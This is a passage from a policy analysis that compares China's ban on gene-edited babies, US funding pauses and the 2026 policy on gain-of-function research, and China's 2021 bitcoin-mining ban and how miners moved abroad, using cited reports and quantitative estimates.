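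The lack of reported births is weaker evidence that the ban has worked than it looks. An edited child looks like any other, and only someone who sequenced the child's DNA and knew what to look for would find the change. The world learned of the first twins because the scientist wanted it to. Now that implanting an edited embryo can bring seven years in prison, a team that did it would have a strong reason to keep it secret. If each secret birth had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that five such births had all stayed secret would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

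The court found that He Jiankui and his colleagues had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", and a ban deters these motives differently. The new law should work well against scientists who want fame, because they have to publish their work, which reveals the crime. A clinic that sells edited embryos to wealthy couples can keep its work secret if its customers are discreet, so its chance of being caught depends on whether staff or patients talk.

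Even if there really have been no more births, the criminal law may not be the main reason. Demand for editing is low because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have a clinic test several embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would mainly help the few couples who can't produce an unaffected embryo. The technique also remains risky, and a doctor who produced a sick child would have to answer to the parents as well as the police. Scientists also learned from the reaction in 2018 that a breach would damage their careers.

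The best comparison is with countries that have no specific law against creating gene-edited babies. The United States is one, as explained below, and nobody has reported an edited birth there either. If such births are equally absent with and without the threat of prison, most of the restraint probably comes from low demand, poor safety and professional condemnation. The Chinese law may still have stopped somebody, but with one known case before it and none since, the numbers are too small to tell.

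These other restraints could weaken. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported in June that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and that other scientists feared what might follow. Better techniques would make implantation safer and therefore more tempting. Public opinion in China might not compensate for the weaker restraints. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, surveyed 1,080 people and found that only 12 percent of those with the least education had heard of the He Jiankui case, compared with 44 percent of those with the most. A government that quietly relaxed the ban might face anger from scientists abroad but only a modest audience cost at home.

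### Uneven enforcement

A recent scandal over somatic editing raises doubts about how closely China monitors its hospitals. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) describes a girl in Shanghai with a mild developmental condition whose parents paid $860,000 for a customised treatment. The hospital approved it before test results showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys. The girl died within days of the injection in March 2025. The team then published its preclinical results in *Nature* without mentioning her.

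Science and the website Retraction Watch exposed the death in July 2026. According to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026), the hospital had until then paid only a modest fine to a local health authority, and national regulators had not needed to approve the trial. The lead scientist lost his job in November after a government inquiry. Several researchers told Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose harm to patients in trials, and a second death, in a trial led by the Shanghai company HuidaGene, had stayed hidden for about 15 months.

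The girl's treatment was not germline editing and took place before Order 818 was in force, so it doesn't prove that the current ban can be evaded. But it shows that a prominent team at a leading hospital could conceal a death for more than a year. A successful pregnancy with an edited embryo would be much harder to detect. In both this case and He Jiankui's, officials acted forcefully only after the press had published the story, which resembles campaign-style enforcement. Li adds that several departments share oversight of gene editing, which can leave gaps, and that evidence is hard to collect because the work is technical.

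China's new rewards for informants address part of this problem. Their success will depend on local health departments, which may have to investigate hospitals that bring their cities prestige and investment.

### The American budget clause

The United States gets a similar result by different means. No federal law specifically makes it a crime to implant an edited embryo, but anyone who wants to do so needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and clinical trials. Normally a trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in the agency's annual budget that forbids it to spend money acknowledging any application for a trial with heritably modified embryos. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never start.

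The American clause is part of a yearly budget, so it lapses unless Congress renews it, whereas China's criminal article stays in force until it is repealed. On paper, this makes the American halt much easier to end. Yet the clause has survived changes of party in the White House and both houses of Congress. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of its draft budget, but the full committee restored it within weeks. The budget has to pass in some form, and few politicians want to be responsible for removing a line that stops "designer babies". Its removal would be public, so other countries would get some warning.

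The clause has a drawback that China's law does not. The FDA can't review a trial even to explain what evidence of safety it would want to see, so companies have no standard to meet. The clause also doesn't restrict laboratory research. A separate budget rule bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but private investors can pay for such work in most states.

### Companies, permissive countries and a call for a moratorium

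Private investors have started to fund research on embryo editing. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported on Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing a way to repair disease-causing genes and wants to show that the benefits of using it in embryos outweigh the risks. Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised about $30 million. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in countries that allow embryo editing, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive has described its current work as safety research. Both companies can stay within American law as long as they work only in the laboratory, but commercial pressure on the budget clause will grow if their results are good.

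Fertility medicine can move abroad easily because a clinic needs only a laboratory, a few specialists and a patient who can travel, and the patient can go home pregnant. Before Congress passed the clause, a New York fertility team made an embryo using a second woman's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy and carry a little DNA. The team implanted the embryo in Mexico, beyond the FDA's reach, and the mother gave birth in 2016. A country cannot prevent this kind of displacement by policing only its own hospitals.

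China's rules apply only partly outside its borders. Order 818 covers research within Chinese territory. The Criminal Law also covers crimes that Chinese citizens commit abroad, but prosecutors may choose not to pursue those with a maximum sentence of three years or less. So a Chinese doctor who implanted an edited embryo in Dubai would face a serious legal risk only if a court considered the case "especially serious". Foreign companies working outside China do not face this risk.

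Other governments have been reducing the number of places where this work could move. Japan's parliament passed a law in July 2026 that prohibits implanting genome-edited fertilised eggs in humans or animals. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* (2026), offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The maximum prison term is longer than China's seven years, although no such birth is known to have taken place in Japan.

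Scientific and industry bodies have tried to discourage germline editing in countries that have no law against it. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on germline editing in people. A group of prominent scientists, including one of CRISPR's inventors, had asked for a temporary global halt in 2019. These bodies can make it harder for an offender to publish, find partners or hire respected colleagues. This pressure works best on people who want a scientific career, and much less well on a company that can pay for its own trials and find its own patients.

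## US funding pauses on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or enhances an existing one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), US policy focuses on altered or enhanced pathogens, such as a flu virus made deadlier or more contagious. Scientists who do this work hope to learn which natural strains could become dangerous and to have vaccines ready. Critics fear that an altered virus will infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic.

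The federal government restrains these experiments mainly by refusing to pay for them. This affects scientists who depend on federal grants or contracts and foreign laboratories that receive American money, but it doesn't stop companies, foundations or foreign governments from funding their own work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law backs laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. A partial exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use or transfer certain listed pathogens and toxins. The budget clause on edited embryos also stops private clinics, but a private laboratory that wants to alter an unlisted virus generally needs no federal permission.

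Experiments are hard to classify as gain-of-function research because nobody knows for certain what an altered virus will do until someone has made it. US rules have therefore relied heavily on predictions of the result, and the scientist applying for the grant is often the first to make one.

### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that two groups had made the virus able to spread between ferrets through the air. H5N1 researchers then stopped their work for about a year, though no government had ordered them to, and resumed in January 2013. New federal rules for such research followed in February, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

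The US government imposed its own pause after accidents in 2014 at two federal laboratories, one handling anthrax and the other bird flu. On 17 October it stopped new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The government said it chose these viruses because they spread by the respiratory route and could cause a pandemic (U.S. Government, 2014). Scientists could still study natural strains and run computer models.

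The pause stopped work under federal contracts, but the government only asked scientists with existing grants to stop. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, wrote to the leaders of 18 projects and asked them to assess whether the pause applied to their experiments. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project by declaring in writing that public health or national security urgently required it.

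Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives a later count from Francis Collins, then NIH's director. The pause had stopped 21 projects, 10 of which eventually received money through exemptions. The agencies that had originally chosen to support the work also decided which projects to exempt, although those 10 may have been the most useful for public health.

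The government had expected its review of the risks to take 12 months and had promised to end the pause once it adopted a new policy, but adopting the policy took 38 months. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose experiments had raised concerns, welcomed the end of the pause. After three years without American money for the bird flu studies it had put on hold, he still hoped to resubmit his proposals for them.

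### Four reviews under the 2017 framework

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December. NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, had just adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals. Funding agencies were to refer a proposal to a department panel if they reasonably anticipated it would involve an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The panel would judge whether the science was sound, whether the possible benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

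Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, saw a loophole in the requirement to look for safer methods. Only a dangerous experiment can answer some questions, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become extremely contagious. A scientist asking such a question could truthfully say that no safer method existed. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Collins didn't think the framework changed much, because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause.

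The panel has reviewed four projects, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office. Two dated from 2013, and the pause had forced their leaders to spend the money on other work. The panel found both acceptable with changes, and ASPR's *Research Reviews* records that NIH's infectious disease institute released the funds in 2019. The scientists on a third project won approval with extra safeguards but then switched to methods that didn't require an enhanced pathogen, the Congressional Research Service reports.

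So few reviews could mean that scientists proposed very little dangerous work, or that funding agencies referred very little of it. In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the framework and concluded that it allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore couldn't be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should, and GAO recommended a clear standard for "reasonably anticipated".

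In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy to clear up such doubts. It combined the review of enhanced pathogens with the rules for "dual-use" research, whose results somebody could misuse to make a weapon. The new rules covered more studies than the old ones but were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Funding agencies would still decide which projects needed the stricter review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities spent the year preparing for it.

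### The order signed a day earlier

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 oversight policy. Until then, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States. They were to end such funding in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. The order also called for a strategy, due within 180 days, for research conducted without federal funding.

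NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research after 7 May 2025 and withdrew its notice on how to apply the 2024 policy. On 18 June, it announced in *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) that it was suspending existing projects and would not consider exceptions. Grant holders had until 30 June to search their own work for anything the agency had missed. As written, these measures were much stricter than the 2014 pause.

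NIH mostly suspended projects that critics of gain-of-function research weren't worried about. The 40 projects it named in July included studies of bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025). The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

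Ebright accused the NIH staff in charge of virology grants of nullifying the order by failing to report their own projects, and said dozens of SARS, MERS and bird flu studies should have been on the list. NIH said it strongly supported the order. The order's wording may also have kept studies off the list. It covered any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have "significant societal consequences", but didn't define how serious those had to be. Officials could therefore apply the phrase to a tuberculosis study and not to a coronavirus study without openly defying the order.

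The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025 with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH until August, told Britschgi that the White House had no practical reason to miss the deadline. He said the arguments at NIH were mostly about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. As in 2014, the government had tied the end of a suspension to a new policy, so the delay prolonged the suspension.

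### The policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers two broad categories, dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern". In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

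An experiment is dangerous gain-of-function research if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or better at spreading;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
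- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The prohibition also covers creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes made from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules.

| Category | Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of function | Meets the definition of dangerous research | Prohibited |
| Gain of function | Might meet the definition | Allowed after a federal review body advises that it does not |
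| International | Takes place in a country of concern, or abroad with a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
| International | Could pose a threat, in another country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after officials assess the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, whereas the new definition covers agents that harm people, animals, plants or even materials. It also depends on finer judgements. Agencies can't fund an experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but a proposal can go to review if experts would expect that outcome only with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy quantifies neither phrase. A footnote adds that some of this research will help to produce medical treatments and that this benefit should count against the possible harm, so the prohibition includes a cost-benefit judgement.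 Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, reported that Lipsitch thought the ways of implementing the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

The scientist leading a project first decides, in writing, whether the work meets either gain-of-function definition. If it might, a committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five expert members, helps weigh the risks and benefits. Before federal review, the scientist and the committee must write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. The funding agency checks the scientist's statement. A single review body for the whole government then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 for some emergencies and national security projects. The funding agency makes the final decision. The policy calls the review body independent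 and bars members with conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set up the body.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Officials may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, which gives universities a reason to watch their staff. Each award must also state that compliance is material to payment, which makes it easier to sue a recipient for fraud after a false certification. Scientists who find that their work has become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and report it within 24 hours. They can lose funding even for failing to recognise it.

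The review body may audit up to 25 percent of the statements that a project is safe each year. If it audits the full 25 percent and recognises every false statement, the penalty must be at least three times the gain from lying (G) to deter it under Avenhaus's inspection model, because G/(G + 3G) = 0.25. If auditors recognise only half of the false statements they check, the penalty must be at least seven times the gain. A five-year ban probably exceeds that for a laboratory that depends on NIH grants, but perhaps not for one with plenty of private money. Audits also deter only people who know that their statement is false, because a scientist who sincerely reads the definition narrowly doesn't expect a penalty.

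NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps everything the agency paused in 2025 on hold until the review body exists and NIH has issued detailed guidance. The policy allowed 90 days for the body and 120 for the guidance, though another passage gives agencies 180 days. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, expected implementation in mid-November (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Neither the body nor the guidance seems to have appeared by early December.

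### Work that federal money does not pay for

A university that receives federal life-science money must now check all its life-science research, including privately funded work, against the gain-of-function definitions. Once a year it must report any privately funded work that meets them to its main federal funder. The policy strongly encourages it to stop such work but doesn't require it to. Institutions with no federal funding don't have to report, but the policy encourages them to adopt similar procedures, and failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

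Officials had known for years that federal oversight didn't cover research the government hadn't funded. In 2022 Boston University said that federal rules didn't apply to one of its pathogen studies for this reason, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. In 2023 GAO and the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended extending oversight to private research. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* raised the question of whether agencies had the power to do that without Congress. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would require new legislation. It leaves further steps on private research to a working group, although Trump's order had required a strategy by 1 November 2025.

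The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* says it is difficult to tell how much privately funded research the federal rules would cover if they applied to it. There is therefore no reliable way to measure how many experiments moved to private funders after the funding pauses of 2014 and 2025.

A more famous claim about displacement is that the 2014 pause drove dangerous coronavirus research to Wuhan, China. NIH did pay for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. In 2016 NIH grant managers flagged some of the proposed experiments for review. An NIH committee decided that the pause didn't apply, relying largely on EcoHealth's assurances, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account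 of internal emails by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know.

Britschgi calls this gain-of-function research and says the 2017 panel should have reviewed it but never did. NIH's committee had concluded that the pause didn't cover the experiments. The emails support the criticism that NIH trusted the grantee too much. They don't show that the pause displaced research to China, because they concern a project that NIH continued to fund. Evidence of displacement would have to include an experiment that stopped in the United States because of the pause and then started in Wuhan.

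Whether any of this research led to COVID-19 is also in dispute. Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., have asserted that gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the virus. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* argues the opposite, and some scientists think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. The bat viruses in the American-funded Wuhan studies were only distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19.

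The 2026 policy should at least prevent American taxpayers from again paying for dangerous gain-of-function research in China. But a funder that withdraws also loses its right to demand reports and set conditions, and a foreign government can replace the money. The policy encourages the rest of the world to stop this research, but has no way to enforce this on laboratories that don't want American funds.

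### Rules that each administration replaced

The Obama administration paused the funding, and the first Trump administration restored it with a review process. The Biden administration rewrote that process, and the second Trump administration discarded the new version a day before it was due to take effect. The 2026 policy replaces the 2024 policy and guidance from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Congress did not have to vote on any of these changes.

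The 2017 decision loosened the limits and the 2024 and 2026 decisions tightened them, so a scientist can't safely assume that a pause will soon end or that a permission will last. Universities had spent a year developing procedures for the 2024 policy, and one that expects the next president to replace the current rules has less reason to invest in following them.

The ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern has a firmer basis than the rest of the current halt. The executive order cites a provision that Congress passed in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which a president can't repeal alone. Congress has also considered the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a board within the executive branch to review federal funding for high-risk life-science research. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, but it was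 still awaiting a full Senate vote in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. Such a law would be harder to undo than an executive policy, but the board would have no authority over private work.

### The dispute over preparedness

Many microbiologists object that broad limits will leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) warns that shutting down the categories of research in the new policy would impede the response to infectious disease. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* reports that the society has described the experiments that raise safety concerns as "an extremely small subset" of gain-of-function research. The society's chief strategy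 officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

The scientific argument for gain-of-function research is that dangerous strains will evolve whether or not anyone studies them. If two natural samples of bird flu each carry a different worrying mutation, a strain with both could emerge. A laboratory that made that strain first could find out whether it survives and how harmful it is. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board when the 2014 pause ended, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist" and wanted research to stay ahead of it.

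Those who want binding limits reply that the most dangerous experiments have produced little of use. Lipsitch said in 2017 that genetically modified viruses had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". He doubted that better facilities would prevent accidents, because human error had caused them repeatedly. An infected worker who leaves the building can spread a virus more effectively than a leak through the laboratory's defences. Lipsitch wanted the 2014 moratorium to cover privately funded research too. Ebright argues that the research is just as dangerous in the United States as in China, so cutting off foreign laboratories is not enough. He wants a clear definition, monitoring, and the loss of federal funding for institutions whose scientists break the rules.

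The two sides are partly talking about different experiments. Lipsitch's criticism is about modified viruses that could start a pandemic, while the microbiologists are defending a much larger field that the new wording might also cover. A narrow rule would answer much of the microbiologists' objection but give scientists a stronger reason to describe their work as just outside its scope. The 2025 suspension stopped tuberculosis research and let nearly all the virus research continue, so it gave the microbiologists good grounds for complaint and did little to satisfy the critics.

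## Bans on bitcoin mining and where the miners went

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining applied to every miner in the country, unlike American funding rules, which have little effect on laboratories that fund themselves. Officials could enforce the ban by cutting off electricity. But miners could run the same machines elsewhere, and many did so within months.

Mining machines compete to guess a number that completes the next entry in bitcoin's ledger. De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*, estimated that in May 2021 about 2.9 million machines were making 160 quintillion guesses a second and drawing some 13 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. An exahash is a quintillion guesses, so the network's total computing power, or hashrate, was about 160 exahashes per second (EH/s).

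Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the mining puzzle so that someone solves it about every ten minutes, however many machines are competing. This gives miners abroad a reason to expand whenever one country bans mining. If a country with 44 percent of the computing power switched it all off, the puzzle would become easier and the remaining 56 percent would share the same supply of new coins. Each remaining machine would earn about 1.8 times (1/0.56) as many coins as before. In June 2021 bitcoin's price fell to about half its April peak, which cancelled most of that gain in dollars, but a machine running abroad still earned more than one sitting idle in China.

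A bitcoin mine needs machines, cheap power and an internet connection, but it doesn't have to be near customers. Chinese miners were already used to moving. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent to 61.1 percent during the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower there was cheap, while the share of coal-rich Xinjiang fell from 55.1 percent to 9.6 percent. Miners trucked their computers thousands of miles between the two regions, according to *Bitcoin mining crackdown led to a 17% rise in carbon emissions* (Tully, 2022). China's share of world mining had also fallen before the ban, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021.

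### How China closed the mines

China had restricted cryptocurrency trading since 2017 but had left mining alone. On 21 May 2021 a financial stability committee of the State Council promised to crack down on both. The provinces then carried out most of the crackdown, and *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) gives the dates. Inner Mongolia, which had drafted a ban on new mines in February, published eight measures against mining on 25 May. Officials in Xinjiang ordered mines at industrial plants to close on 9 June. Three days later Yunnan's energy bureau said it would cut off miners' power. On 18 June Sichuan told electricity companies to "screen, clean up and terminate" their mining customers and barred local authorities from approving new projects.

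A notice in Sichuan then ordered 26 mines to close and power companies to stop supplying all cryptocurrency mines by that Sunday, according to an AFP report carried by Hong Kong Free Press. Officials visited the sites to make sure operators had shut down and removed the machines. Elsewhere, authorities encouraged citizens to report illegal mines. The central bank summoned banks and the payment company Alipay and told them to cut off services for virtual currencies.

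Controlling the electricity supply was effective because a large mine can't hide its consumption from its supplier. Officials didn't need to prove a crime, as a court had to in the case of He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, or even identify the mine's owner. This approach is much less effective against a miner who buys power directly from a small dam or hides a few machines inside a legitimate factory or data centre. China also still let companies develop, make and sell mining machines, so anyone who wanted to start again could buy the equipment domestically.

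### What the hashrate figures can show

The world's hashrate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Analysts infer the hashrate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, so figures for a single day are noisy. By 21 December it had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s. The ban interrupted the growth of bitcoin mining for about half a year.

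China's share of that mining is much harder to estimate. Cambridge's map relies on data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Four pools, with between a third and 44 percent of the world's hashrate, reported the locations of their members' internet addresses. Because some miners hide their locations by connecting through foreign servers, the map showed about 3 percent of world mining in Germany and about 2 percent in Ireland, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

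Cambridge's warning about such disguises casts doubt on the reported zero for July and August 2021, but the initial shutdown seems to have been real. De Vries and colleagues observed that data from mining pools had located 44 percent of mining in China before the crackdown, and that the network's hashrate was 45 percent lower in early July than in May. If many Chinese miners had just changed their addresses and carried on, the total would have fallen by less. Nearly all of them probably switched off in June, so the reported zero was probably close to the truth at the start of July. Some then probably restarted over the summer behind foreign addresses, which would make the figure wrong by the end of August. By September those miners had apparently grown confident enough to use Chinese servers again, which respond faster and so lose them less money.

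Figures since then mostly come from Hashrate Index, a research service owned by the mining company Luxor. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method as a weighted blend of pool data, sales of mining machines and the use of firmware, the software that runs them. *2024 Year in Review* (Farahani, Harper and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method was built because a pool may record where an owner logs in, which can be far from the mine. But the method depends on private data and "best estimates", so outsiders can't check it. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the earlier series, and some of the apparent fall from 22 percent to 14 percent may come from the change of method.

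| Date | China's reported share | China's hashrate (EH/s) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, before the ban | 44% | about 70 | Internet addresses |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Internet addresses |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Internet addresses |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 | Internet addresses |
| 2024 | 13.75% | 110 | Hashrate Index blend |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index blend |
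| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | Hashrate Index blend |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index blend |

The late 2025 figure comes from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and the latest comes from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). If these figures are accurate, miners in China now make more guesses per second than before the ban, even though the country's share has fallen by nearly three quarters.

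Miners in China probably use less electricity than they did before the ban, because machines have become far more efficient. The recent Antminer S21 needs about 15 watts for each trillion guesses per second. At that efficiency, 115 EH/s takes 1.7 GW, and machines half as efficient would take about 3.5 GW. China's 44 percent of the network in May 2021 used roughly 5.7 GW. So whether the ban has held depends partly on whether mining is measured by guesses per second, electricity use or share of the world total.

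### Where the machines went

The United States gained the most. Its share of mining on Cambridge's map rose from 16.8 percent in April 2021 to 35.4 percent in August and 37.8 percent in January 2022. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8.2 percent to 18.1 percent between April and August 2021. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) reports that owners of Chinese machines flooded mining companies there, even very small ones, with calls asking for space.

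George and colleagues didn't have to rely on the map alone, because they could look for mining in electricity and trade records. They first asked what the ban did to electricity use in China. A simple comparison of use before and after May 2021 would mix up the ban with the weather, the economy and the pandemic. They therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the four main mining provinces (Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia) with the change in the other provinces over the same months. In slightly simplified form, their equation is

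Yᵢₜ = β(Mᵢ × Pₜ) + γXᵢₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ.

Y is the electricity that province i used in month t. M equals 1 for a mining province and 0 otherwise, and P equals 1 from May 2021 onward. X covers the weather, α the province's normal level for the season, and δ anything that affected every province that month, such as a jump in bitcoin's price. ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the effect of the ban, provided that the two groups of provinces would have followed parallel paths without it. They did so before the ban, and allowing for lockdowns and a separate energy-saving policy made little difference.

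By this estimate, the ban cut electricity use by 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month in each mining province, or about 5 percent. The total for the four provinces was 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59 percent of China's electricity use. That is an average of 6.4 GW, a little more than the 5.7 GW that bitcoin mining in China had probably been using. The similarity of the two figures supports the estimate, though it should be somewhat lower because it covers the period to July 2023, and some mining had returned by then. Closures of mines for other cryptocurrencies may account for some of the difference.

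Sichuan was the only one of the four where electricity use did not fall. George and colleagues suggest that miners there found power at small dams off the grid, and that the provincial government was slower to enforce the ban.

After China banned bitcoin mining, its exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose by 30 percent compared with exports of similar products such as scanners and keyboards. Sales to the United States accounted for the increase. American imports of mining machines rose by 58 percent in a similar comparison, and the equipment went mainly to states that already had large mines, including Texas and Georgia.

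Electricity use in five American mining states grew by 416 GWh a month per state, or 2.4 percent, relative to the rest of the country. All of the increase came from businesses and industry, not households. According to records from more than 1,000 fossil-fuel power plants, coal plants older than 18 years generated about 10 percent more in the mining states and ran for an extra 1.8 hours a day, while similar plants elsewhere were winding down. Newer coal plants and gas plants did not change their output.

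George and colleagues analysed both countries together to find how much of the Chinese reduction the American increase offset. Monthly electricity use fell by 1,692 GWh in each of the four Chinese provinces and rose by 419 GWh in each of the five American states. The total American increase of 2,095 GWh offset 31 percent of the total Chinese decrease of 6,768 GWh. For electricity from fossil fuels, the offset was 37 percent.

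These percentages are uncertain. The combined analysis gives a much larger fall in China than the analysis of China alone, but almost the same rise in the United States. Dividing the American increase by the smaller Chinese decrease of 4,679 GWh gives a loss of 44 percent, and the same calculation for fossil fuels gives 54 percent. Neither set of percentages counts relocation to Kazakhstan or Russia. George and colleagues found no significant increase in other mining countries' electricity use, but their comparison allows for each country's existing trend. Kazakhstan's mining industry was already growing fast, so the comparison may have missed relocation there. About a third is therefore a reasonable low estimate of how much of the ban's effect was lost to displacement.

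In *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems*, Gill, Stinner and Tyrell (2026) located 112 working mines in the United States at the end of 2024, totalling 9.2 GW, with over half of that capacity in Texas. In Texas counties where miners set up, wholesale electricity prices at night rose by 19.9 percent. Some miners moved into old industrial sites, including a former aluminium works that already had a heavy-duty grid connection.

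George and colleagues think AI data centres would be harder to move than bitcoin mines, since their owners invest more in cooling and fibre-optic cables. But a cloud company can still move the computing by sending a job to a data centre in another country. AI chips are also easier to repurpose than bitcoin machines, which can do very little except mine. The graphics processors in AI data centres can train models, render video or analyse data.

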